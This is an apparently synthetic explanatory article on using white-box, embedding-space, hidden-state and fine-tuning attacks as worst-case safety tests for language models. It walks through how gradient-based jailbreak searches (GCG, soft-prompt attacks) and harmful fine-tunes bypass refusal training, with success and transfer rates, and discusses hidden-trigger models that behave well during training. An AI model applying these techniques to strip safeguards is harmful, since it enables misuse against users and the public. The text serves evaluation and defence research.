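# White-box, embedding-space and fine-tuning attacks as worst-case safety tests

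## What the attacks change inside a language model

Testers usually check the safety of a large language model by sending it text requests, some of them harmful, and counting how often it complies. In white-box, embedding-space and fine-tuning attacks, the tester alters numbers inside the model, either those the model computes while answering or those stored in it during training, and then looks for the same harmful answers. These attacks are strong because the tester has more access to the model than a realistic user has. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare the practice to structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the load it will carry in use.

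Testing a model with prompts leaves two gaps that strong attacks might fill. A model that refuses every request a tester tried may still comply with one the tester didn't think of. And if the model's weights are public, an attacker doesn't need clever prompts. How well a strong attack fills either gap depends on which numbers it changes, and understanding those changes requires some knowledge of how a model turns a request into an answer.

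### From a request to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the question of how to embezzle money as an example of a request that a model should decline. Before the model processes the question, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an index number in a fixed vocabulary. Each index picks out one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that is typically thousands of numbers long. From then on, the model works only with vectors.

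The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on every position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

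where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $h_0$ is the embedding. For a sense of scale, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model on the common Llama design with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A question of twenty tokens would produce about 2.6 million hidden-state numbers on its way up through such a model.

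Attention looks only backwards, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole request. The model multiplies the final hidden state at that position by one more matrix, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

(LN is a rescaling step and $L$ is the number of layers.) In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example with a four-word vocabulary, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

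Each new token becomes part of the model's input, so the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. An answer that begins with agreement tends to continue complying, and attackers exploit this. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) optimise one of their attacks only toward a short affirmative opening, then let the model write the rest and judge the result.

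### Weights, loss and gradients

The weights are the numbers that training has fixed: the embedding matrix, $W_U$ and the many matrices inside the layers. Most of what a weight does is multiply. A weight matrix $W$ turns an incoming vector $x$ into an outgoing one,

$$y = Wx.$$

A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, and no prompt can change them. A prompt changes the hidden states, which exist only for that request.

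Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{correct next token}).$$

In the toy vocabulary, the loss is about 0.8 if the correct word had probability 0.44, and about 2.5 if it had probability 0.08.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight:

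$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_n}\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight rose slightly. The gradient as a whole therefore points in the direction of steepest increase, and, as Tsvetkov (2022), in *Undergrad NLP*, explains, gradient descent moves the opposite way:

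$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, repeats this step over a huge amount of writing.

The same arithmetic works for numbers other than weights, and the "correct" token doesn't have to come from a real document. An attacker can treat a compliant reply to a harmful request as correct, then compute the slope of the loss with respect to any number the loss depends on, including an embedding or a hidden state. Most of the gradient-based attacks in this literature are defined by the choice of a target text and a set of numbers that may change.

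### Where each attack acts

Input-space attacks, whether the text is chosen by hand or with gradients, change only the tokens a model receives. Searching with gradients is awkward because the gradient at the input gives a direction in which to move an embedding, and a step in that direction almost always ends between the rows of the embedding matrix, at a point that matches no token. Methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) therefore use the gradients to shortlist real tokens, try the candidates, and keep the best. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe, so no such search can be exhaustive. The search produces ordinary text that anybody can paste into a chat window.

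An embedding-space attack drops the requirement that the vectors match real tokens. The attacker perturbs the input embeddings, or replaces them, to lower the loss. Twenty positions in the model described above hold 81,920 numbers, and the attacker can adjust each one continuously. The resulting vectors may not correspond to any text, in which case no user could type them.

A hidden-state attack makes the same kind of change further along:

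$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

The attacker chooses the vector $\delta$, and the limit $\epsilon$ keeps it small relative to the hidden state it disturbs. The remaining layers run as usual on the altered state. In one version of the attack, Jiang and colleagues optimise a separate $\delta$ for every position in every prompt. In the other, they add one fixed vector throughout, which researchers call steering. An embedding-space attack is in effect a hidden-state attack at layer zero. Che and colleagues use the term "model tampering attacks" for both of these and for changes to the weights.

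Changes to embeddings and hidden states last only until the run ends, but a change to the weights persists, and the attacker can share the altered model. The usual way to change the weights is fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples chosen to bring out unwanted behaviour or knowledge. Testers also try benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless text, because ordinary customisation can unintentionally weaken safeguards.

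Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, and together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. According to course slides from Princeton NLP (2026), LoRA is based on the hypothesis that the change a task needs lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and it matches or approaches full fine-tuning on most tasks. A variant that also compresses the frozen weights can fine-tune a model of 65 billion weights on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, so changing the weights of a large open model does not require a data centre.

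The table sets out who can do what.

| Attack | What it changes | Access it takes | Who has it: open-weight model | Who has it: closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chosen by hand | The tokens of the prompt | Sending prompts and reading replies | Anyone | Every user |
| Text chosen with gradients | The tokens of the prompt | Gradients for the search; prompts alone to reuse the result | Anyone able to run the model | For the search, the developer or a thief of the weights; for reuse, every user |
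| Embedding-space attack | Input vectors, for one run | Control over the model's internal computation | Anyone able to run the model | The developer, auditors it admits, or a thief of the weights |
| Hidden-state attack | Vectors at one or more layers, for one run | Control over the model's internal computation | Anyone able to run the model | The developer, auditors it admits, or a thief of the weights |
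| Harmful or benign fine-tune | The weights, lastingly | The weights, or a service that trains on uploaded examples | Anyone able to train the model | The developer, a thief of the weights, or a customer of a fine-tuning service |

Outsiders can also search for a text attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one, since they only need to be able to send prompts to the closed model.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines levels of access to a model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers weights, hidden states and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, where an auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. A company could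 in principle use this arrangement to let an outsider try every attack in the table without handing over the weights.

Fine-tuning services do not fit neatly on this scale. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the customer uploads data and observes the resulting model's outputs. The customer changes the weights without seeing them and has no access to gradients or hidden states. A paying stranger may therefore be able to make a lasting change to the whole model but not to add a small vector at one layer, although providers can screen the uploads. How "strong" an attack is depends as much on how the model is released as on the mathematics. With an open-weight model, a stranger can do everything listed in the table at home.

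### Refusal, forgetting and ability

Developers try to prevent harmful answers in two quite different ways, and an attack that succeeds means something different against each.

Refusal training changes how a model responds while leaving its knowledge in place. One common form, preference training, uses pairs of replies labeled to show which to accept. Jurafsky and Martin give an example for a question about embezzlement, in which one reply calls embezzling a felony and declines, and the other begins to explain how to do it. Training makes the declining reply more likely. It doesn't directly target what the model has learned about expense reports, so most of that knowledge probably survives.

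Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains a model that has already learned a hazardous subject to do badly on texts about that subject, the "forget" set, while keeping its performance on unrelated texts, the "retain" set. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes safeguards that rely on refusal from those that rely on ignorance. Strong attacks can help show whether unlearning produces ignorance or only a deeper kind of refusal.

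A model has an ability if some input or setting can make it produce a behaviour, and a tendency to use that ability if the behaviour appears across the requests people make. Good refusal training removes most of the tendency but leaves the ability. Elicitation, any method of getting a model to show the most it can do, measures ability.

Attacks give clearer evidence about a model's abilities than about its tendencies. Suppose an attacker optimises a single small vector on some biology questions, and the model then answers other questions correctly. A vector of that size could hardly have supplied the new answers, so the knowledge was very probably already in the weights. Che and colleagues build their attacks to work on any prompt because an attack fitted to one multiple-choice question might simply force the right letter. Tendencies can't be checked this way, because bad behaviour takes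 no special knowledge and a strong enough attack might produce it in a model that would never have shown it otherwise. Fine-tuning results are hard to interpret even for ability, because the training examples can teach the material that the test is meant to uncover.

### Scores and controls

Attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attack produces the unwanted output. A judge, usually another model, decides which outputs count. The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so a rate from one try per request is not comparable with a rate from the best of a hundred tries.

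The StrongREJECT score rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is, so a vague half-answer scores below a detailed one. But a fluent, detailed answer can score well even if its errors would make anyone who relied on it fail.

WMDP-Bio measures the fraction of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing scores about 0.25. Che and colleagues record 0.70 for an ordinary Llama 3 model with eight billion weights before any unlearning, which leaves a range of about 0.45 for measuring forgetting and recovery. The test covers only knowledge that fits into a multiple-choice question, so a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

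None of these scores means much without a measure of the model's general ability. Fine-tuning strong enough to eliminate refusals can also leave a model too damaged to be useful. Hossain and colleagues found that, without a limit on this damage, tampered models could look harmful on StrongREJECT while lacking the competence to give practical help. Their main comparison therefore includes only attacks that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth. General ability also matters when evaluating defences, because a model that scores 0.25 on WMDP-Bio may have forgotten hazardous biology, or unlearning may have damaged it so badly that it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

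Hidden-state attacks also need a random control. Any network will fail if disturbed enough, so a failure under attack may reflect general fragility rather than a hidden capacity for harm. Jiang and colleagues compare optimised vectors with random ones drawn from within the same size limit. If the optimised vector produces compliance and the random vectors do not, the weakness lies in particular directions. The comparison does not show how the weakness arose, or whether any typed prompt would push the hidden state the same way.

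This last uncertainty matters less for a model with public weights, since an attacker can apply the vector or the fine-tune directly, just as the tester did. But most people will use a model through text, and many models' weights will never be released. In those cases a strong attack can only serve as a proxy for prompts that nobody has tried yet, and it may be a poor one, so it is unclear how much a successful attack shows about the model as people will use it.

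## What an attack stronger than any real one can prove

Testing a model with prompts gives a lower bound on how bad its worst behaviour is, but no upper bound. If one of a thousand harmful requests works, the model's worst behaviour is at least as bad as that reply. If none works, its worst behaviour could still be anything, because the tester has seen only its responses to those thousand inputs. Casper and colleagues make the same point about black-box audits, where a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot guarantee their absence without further assumptions.

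One such assumption is that later use will resemble the test. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, works through a simple case, with training steps in place of tests. Suppose that each reply is acceptable with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others, and that every value of $p$ seems equally likely beforehand. After $m$ acceptable replies in a row, the chance of at least one bad reply in the next $n$ is

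$$1 - \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,m+n}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,m}\,dp} = 1 - \frac{m+1}{m+n+1} = \frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After 10,000 clean tests, that comes to about 1 per cent for the next 100 uses, 50 per cent for the next 10,000 and 99 per cent for the next million. Hubinger calls the starting assumption about $p$ conservative, so the real risk may be lower. But the calculation assumes that requests arrive at random, whereas attackers look for requests that work and can reuse any they find.

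### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues' comparison with load-tested buildings relies on loads lying on a single scale. A floor that holds three tonnes will hold one tonne spread the same way. Attacks on language models have no such scale, and a model could withstand a vector added at its twelfth layer but fail against a cleverly worded prompt. The natural alternative is to compare attacks by inclusion, so that a tester's attack is at least as strong as a real attacker's if the tester's options include everything the real attacker could do. Only some of the usual strong attacks meet that standard.

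Engineers also have to choose how far beyond the expected load to test. A house that collapses under fifty times its expected load isn't badly built. Che and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how best to turn the results of model evaluations into recommendations. Among other things, evaluators still lack a sensible margin for how much stronger test attacks should be than the attacks they expect.

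### Relaxed adversarial training

In AI safety, the idea goes back to a worry that a model might behave well throughout training and badly afterwards. Hubinger explored it at OpenAI, with guidance from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Following Christiano, he distinguishes acceptable behaviour from good performance. Making an honest mistake or failing to do anything interesting still counts as acceptable, so a developer can hope for a model that always behaves acceptably even if it isn't always right.

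In adversarial training, a second model, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the first behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the first model for each one. But the adversary may be unable to write down the inputs that trigger this behaviour. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large number from a code-breaking challenge. It is known to be the product of two primes, but nobody has published them. A model could behave well until those primes appear in its input. Even with a full description of this rule, an adversary could fail to trigger the bad behaviour, and the model would pass every test until somebody published the primes. Hubinger notes that a date could be a much simpler trigger.

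Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal research notes, argues that this is fair by comparing it to a similar case. If a model contains a rule to kill everyone on seeing the solution to a certain logic puzzle, a tester is entitled to object to the rule without being able to solve the puzzle.

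Hubinger's overseer needs to understand the model well enough to judge inputs that nobody can produce, and Hubinger concludes that the whole approach depends on transparency tools good enough to allow this. Changing the hidden states directly is a cruder substitute. The post *Latent Adversarial Training* starts from the same problem, a model that behaves well because it has detected that it is in training, and describes relaxed adversarial training as a search over distributions of inputs and other more general objects. A vector of hidden-state numbers can serve a similar purpose. The RSA-2048 model has to compute somewhere whether the factors are present, and the result will appear in its hidden states. An attacker who can write to those states might set the result to "present" without factoring anything.

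Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors attack a model's hidden states, which they describe as relaxing the problem. They reason that a model represents concepts more abstractly in its inner layers than in its input, so some failures, including hidden triggers and deception, should be easier to find there. They conclude that robustness to hidden-state attacks supports stronger assurances about worst-case behaviour. But their evidence linking this robustness to robustness against input attacks comes from vision models. Images are continuous, so a small internal change has a better chance of matching some small change to the input, whereas text can't be changed in such small steps. A model could also spread its trigger check across many layers and positions, so that no small vector added at one layer would flip it.

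### The charge of pessimism

A strong attack may also break a model that no user could break. A well-behaved model needs some representation of bad behaviour, if only to recognise a scam or predict what a hostile opponent will do, and an attacker who can alter hidden states may be able to use that representation to make the model behave badly. A developer who treats every such failure as a defect might make a useful model worse while fixing a problem that no typed prompt could cause.

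Christiano anticipated this and set two conditions on pseudo-inputs. It must remain "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a bad one if any exists. These conditions conflict, because every option that makes the adversary's search easier gives the model one more thing to withstand. He would therefore allow "an input that contains X" but rule out a description that already specifies the failure, such as a distribution of inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone. *low vs high stakes alignment* acknowledges that the defender may be unable to win even the relaxed game.

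Che and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own method, that tampering attacks may not work through the same mechanisms as prompts. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues, who quote the claim, call it unsubstantiated. The claim was about code rather than weights, but many critics of strong attacks would probably share the view behind it, that a system should be judged by what it does with the inputs it gets.

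Hubinger's answer is to weight each pseudo-input by how likely it is to come up. If $\alpha$ is a description of an input, he approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment as

$$P(\text{bad}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{bad}\mid\alpha).$$

Multiplying the probability that an input fits the adversary's description by the probability that such an input leads to bad behaviour gives the probability of both. This product can't exceed the total probability of bad behaviour, and equals it when the description covers every input that leads to bad behaviour. A description that fits one input in a million and always leads to failure has a product of 0.000001. One that fits one input in a hundred and leads to failure a tenth of the time has a product of 0.001, a thousand times as much. The adversary can therefore propose any description, because those that fit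 only very unlikely inputs count for little.

Hidden-state attacks and fine-tunes, as testers run them, are not weighted by probability. An optimised vector comes with no estimate of how often a real input would produce the same state, and the true frequency may be zero. The weight is also hard to estimate when the concern is misuse, because the probability that someone will use a particular jailbreak is negligible until somebody discovers it and quite high once it is on a forum.

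Another reply concerns the model rather than its users. Casper and colleagues point out that developers try to remove harmful abilities by fine-tuning, but that these abilities have unexpectedly resurfaced through jailbreaks and further fine-tuning on a few examples. If a strong attack brings out hazardous knowledge, that knowledge was dormant in the weights. It remains a risk if the weights leak, the developer sells fine-tuning, or someone eventually finds the right prompt.

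How much this matters depends on what the developer claims. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and lists total inability to cause one as one of four categories of argument. Any attack that recovers the dangerous ability undermines an argument from inability, even if no prompt could do the same. It doesn't undermine the case of a developer who admits the ability and relies on other protections, but that developer has to show that those protections hold against realistic attackers.

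The reply that an attack reveals a latent ability works better for knowledge than for tendencies, as explained earlier. It fails if the model learned what it displayed from the attack itself. Researchers can check for this by testing the attack on models with known hidden abilities and on models that never saw the hazardous material.

### What success and failure license

The argument is easier to assess in symbols. For a fixed model, let $H(a)$ be the harm, from 0 to 1, that results from attack $a$. Let $R$ be the set of attacks available to a real attacker and $S$ the set available to the tester. The worst cases are

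$$M_R = \max_{a\in R} H(a), \qquad M_S = \max_{a\in S} H(a).$$

If $S$ contains all of $R$, the tester can also use the real attacker's best attack, so $M_S \ge M_R$. This makes $M_S$ an upper bound on real harm, a bound that prompt testing could never provide.

Unfortunately the tester doesn't get to see $M_S$. They see the harm from the best attack they found, $\hat a$, and all they know is that

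$$H(\hat a) \le M_S \quad\text{and}\quad M_R \le M_S.$$

Both quantities lie at or below the same ceiling, and nothing here says which of them is higher.

Suppose the attack succeeds, with $H(\hat a) = 0.9$. Then $M_S$ is at least 0.9, but the tester can't conclude anything about $M_R$ unless the real attacker could use $\hat a$ too. With an open-weight model they could, so $M_R$ is also at least 0.9. (Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included no tampering attacks.) With a closed model, the tester would have to turn the attack into text that still works.

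Now suppose it fails, with $H(\hat a) = 0.1$. Strictly, the tester has learned that $M_S$ is at least 0.1, which is no comfort at all. To get a ceiling they need to know how far the search fell short. Call that shortfall $g = M_S - H(\hat a)$. If $S$ contains $R$,

$$M_R \le H(\hat a) + g.$$

If the shortfall were at most 0.05, real harm would be at most 0.15, but an unknown shortfall gives no upper bound. A mathematical proof that no attack in $S$ exceeds some score would give one without a search. Gradient descent provides no such proof, because it can stop making progress far from the maximum. So a strong attack also gives only a lower bound on $M_S$.

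Testers don't need a proof to make a cautious estimate. They only need $H(\hat a)$ to be at least as large as $M_R$, meaning that the attack they found does at least as well as the best real one. Researchers can look for this pattern by running both kinds of attack on many models. Che and colleagues found it on 64 of 65 models, although they had to use the best prompt attack they tried in place of the best one that exists.

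### An invented model on a line

The possible errors show up in a toy case small enough to work out by hand. This example is invented. A model reads a single token, and each token's embedding is a single number. The vocabulary has three tokens, at −1, 0 and 2. An embedding $e$ causes harm

$$H(e) = \max\big(0,\; 1-(e-c)^2\big),$$

so harm is 1 at the point $c$ and falls to 0 at a distance of 1 on either side. A user can choose only among the three tokens. One tester can choose any number. A second tester must stay within 0.5 of token 0, in the way that many attacks limit the size of a change.

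| Most harmful point | Best a user can do | Best unlimited attack | Best attack within 0.5 of token 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | 0, with any token | 1 | 0.75 |
| $c = 1.9$ | 0.99, with token 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $c = 2$ | 1, with token 2 | 1 | 0 |

With $c=1$, the harmful point is midway between tokens 0 and 2, at a distance of 1 from each. Token −1 is further away, and all three tokens score 0. The unlimited attack still scores 1, although no user can misuse this model, which makes it the clearest case of the pessimism objection. With $c=1.9$, the attack also scores 1, but token 2 is only 0.1 from the harmful point and scores $1-0.1^2 = 0.99$. A tester who sees only the attack's score can't tell the two models apart.

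With $c=2$, the second tester can reach only 0.5, which is 1.5 away from the harmful point. The attack scores 0 because $1-1.5^2$ is negative, but a user who types token 2 scores 1. So a test with access to embeddings can still underestimate the risk from users. With $c=1$, the same limited attack overestimated that risk, scoring 0.75 when users could score only 0.

Removing the limit may not help if the tester relies on gradients. With $c=2$, harm is 0 everywhere below 1, so the slope at token 0 is also 0 and a search that starts there never moves. The search returns 0 even though the tester's options include the harmful point, where harm reaches the strong maximum of 1. On a line, the tester can fix this by starting from several places. A twenty-token prompt in the Llama-style model described earlier has 81,920 numbers to adjust, so it is much harder to know whether the tester has tried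 enough starting points.

### Which attacks include the real attacker's options

Of the usual strong attacks, only an embedding-space attack with no limit on the vectors includes everything a user can type, and only under certain conditions. Each position can take any value, including any row of the embedding matrix, so the tester's options include every prompt of the same length in the same positions, but nothing outside those positions. If the tester optimises twenty vectors and a user writes two thousand words, or works on the model over several turns of conversation, the user has options that the tester lacked. The user also has options the tester lacked if one set of vectors has to work for every request, as in the universal attacks that Che and colleagues use. Such an attack can cover any fixed string of that length, but not a prompt tailored to each request.

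In a hidden-state attack within a small ball, the tester's options don't necessarily include all of the user's. The ball surrounds the state that one prompt produces, and a differently worded prompt may produce a state far outside it. The ball will usually also contain states that no prompt produces. The tester's options and the user's therefore overlap at best, and the test can err in either direction, like the limited attack on the line. The tester's options would include the user's again if the tester could set the hidden states at one layer to any values, for as many positions as the user's prompt takes up and for every token generated afterwards. The later layers depend on the prompt only through those states, so the tester could reproduce the effect of any prompt of that length.

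A fine-tune of a few steps gives no guarantee either. It moves the weights a short way in a direction set by its training examples, and the altered model may not do everything on the tester's questions that the original would do under the best possible prompt. A few steps on biology papers, for example, could leave the RSA-2048 rule unchanged. An unlimited fine-tune does give a valid ceiling, but the ceiling is useless because enough training can teach a model to produce almost any text. The maximum will be close to 1 for every model, whether or not it is dangerous.

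The tester can also count ordinary prompts on the unaltered model among their own options, so that $S$ contains $R$ by definition. But they still have to find a prompt that works.

Since strict bounds are so hard to come by, a tester will mostly have to treat the result of a strong attack as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the attack would succeed anyway. Take some more invented numbers. Before the test, there is a 30 per cent chance that some prompt can break the model. The attack succeeds on 90 per cent of models that a prompt can break, and on 20 per cent of those that no prompt can. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the chance to

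$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2} \approx 0.66,$$

and a failure lowers it to about 0.05. Now make the attack stronger, so that it succeeds on 99 per cent of the breakable models and 95 per cent of the others. A success moves the chance only from 30 to 31 per cent. Failure would still be good news, at about 8 per cent, but hardly any model would earn it. A tester can make success mean more by shrinking the attack, with a smaller ball or fewer training steps, and the price is that a smaller attack may leave out more of what real users can do.

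## Gradient and embedding attacks on chat models

In early 2023, automatic text attacks on chat models mostly failed, and it was unclear whether the models were robust or the attacks were weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to distinguish between these two explanations.

### Attacks that missed prompts known to exist

In one test, two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could add up to thirty tokens to a user's message. An attack succeeded if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84 per cent of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but only 8 per cent of the time on Vicuna, a chat model whose developers had fine-tuned it to avoid such output. GBDA succeeded 1 per cent of the time on Vicuna.

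To test the attacks on cases where a working prompt was known to exist, the team built some by brute force. They put up to a million different short sequences in front of a snippet of text and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, a model nearly always produces "Obama", but it may produce a closing bracket if the earlier text opens a bracket just before the name. The team chose the rarest continuation as the target and used each attack to search for any sequence that would produce it. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of these cases and GBDA solved 3.1 per cent. With ten times as many tokens to change, ARCA still solved only 30.6 per cent and GBDA 9.5 per cent.

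A perfect search would have solved every puzzle, so ARCA's shortfall ($g$ in the previous section) was about 89 percentage points. An attack that misses so many prompts known to exist can't show that Vicuna has no adversarial prompts.

Models that accept pictures were much easier to attack. In these models, an encoder turns the picture into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the embeddings of the text. Pixels vary almost continuously, so ordinary gradient descent works on them, and Carlini and colleagues got the toxic output every time on all four models they tried. They conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed. An attack that works with vectors may not work with text, because a harmful point can lie far from every real token, as in the toy model with $c=1$. But the picture attack is more realistic than most attacks on vectors because anyone can upload a picture,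 although finding the right one takes gradients.

### A search that works on text

The better text attack arrived a month later. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the token search mentioned earlier. It adds a suffix to a harmful request and looks for tokens that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{affirmative opening} \mid \text{request},\ \text{suffix}).$$

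The affirmative opening used as the target has to repeat the request, because a suffix could elicit "Sure" alone by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

Minimising this loss over text is hard because each change means jumping from one token to another. If $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, the gradient gives an estimate of what happens when $v$ replaces the token $x_i$ at position $i$:

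$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i\to v}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx (E_v - E_{x_i})\cdot\nabla_{E_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}.$$

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every token at every position. The estimate is linear, however, and tokens are far enough apart that it often differs from the actual loss after a swap. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist swaps, then computes the actual loss for a random sample of them. With twenty positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, trying every swap would take 640,000 model runs per step. GCG needs a few hundred, but it changes only one token at a time. An attack on embeddings can adjust every number in every vector after one gradient computation, in steps small enough for the linear estimate to stay accurate.

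AutoPrompt, an earlier method, was almost the same as GCG, except that it picked one position in advance and tried swaps only there. Removing that restriction raised the success rate from 3 per cent with AutoPrompt to 57 per cent with GCG when the goal was to make the chat version of Llama 2 produce an exact harmful sentence. GBDA scored zero, but since GCG often succeeded, that score was not evidence that Llama 2 was robust.

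Zou and colleagues also tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests. Suffixes fitted to a single request worked on 99 per cent of requests for Vicuna and 56 per cent for Llama 2. A single suffix fitted to 25 requests worked on 98 per cent of 100 other requests for Vicuna and 84 per cent for Llama 2. On Llama 2, the shared suffix therefore worked more often on new requests than individual suffixes did on the requests they were fitted to. Perhaps a suffix fitted to many requests is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

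The team tested whether GCG's suffixes also work on closed models by optimising some on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then trying them on four commercial models from 2023. At least one of several suffixes worked on 86.6 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent with GPT-4 and 66.0 per cent with PaLM-2, but only 2.1 per cent with Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of the four complied with more than 8 per cent of requests. The team suggests that the suffixes may have transferred so well to the GPT models because Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT. Transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, even though the loss on the open models kept falling.

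### Replacing the suffix with free vectors

An attacker does not need to find real tokens when a model's weights are public. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of the embedding-space attack, which again tries to make the model begin its reply affirmatively. Sometimes the attack instead made the model repeat a phrase over and over.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested the idea much more thoroughly. They leave the weights and the request alone and add between one and twenty free vectors after the request. (Altering the request's own embeddings risked overfitting and worse text.) At each step $t$, they update the vectors $e_{\text{adv}}$ by

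$$e_{\text{adv}}^{t+1} = e_{\text{adv}}^{t} - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(F(e_{\text{request}}\,\|\,e_{\text{adv}}^{t}),\,y)\big),$$

where $F$ is the model, $\|$ joins the two sets of vectors, $y$ is an affirmative opening and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and discards its size. If three entries of the gradient are 0.002, −3 and 0.5, the three numbers change by $-\alpha$, $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. Numbers with gentle slopes therefore move as far as those with steep ones. The team tried five ways of using the gradient and found this one the most stable. They set no limit on how far the vectors could travel, because they wanted the model's worst-case behaviour.

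An individual attack fits new vectors to each request. A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that works across all $N$ requests in a training set:

$$\min_{e_{\text{adv}}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(e^i\,\|\,e_{\text{adv}}),\,y^i\big).$$

The individual attacks took nine steps on average to produce an affirmative opening. Schwinn and colleagues describe this as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on text.

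How often the attack succeeded depended on how they counted. One measure looks only at the answer from the first step at which the affirmative opening appears, and on Llama 2 it gave 68.5 per cent. But every step of the search produces slightly different vectors, and the tester can run the model on each version. The cumulative success rate counts a request as broken if any of the answers succeeds:

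$$CU = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if at least one answer to request $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise. On this measure Llama 2 went to 100 per cent. An affirmative opening doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer complies, so extra attempts help. If each attempt succeeded independently 68.5 per cent of the time, two would give 90 per cent and four would give 99. Successive versions of the same vectors are not independent, so the real gain from each extra attempt is probably smaller.

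Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable for an open model, since an attacker running it locally can keep trying. But it also gives the judge more chances to accept a failed answer. If a judge wrongly accepts one failed answer in twenty, the chance that it accepts at least one of twenty independent failures is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. The team's main judge only looked for stock refusal phrases, so nonsense could pass as compliance. To address this, the team also measured toxicity and perplexity. A toxicity classifier gave significantly higher scores under attack for three of the four chat models, all except Vicuna. The answers also had lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable. That makes jumbled words unlikely, but repetitive text is predictable too, and the team did not check whether the answers were correct.

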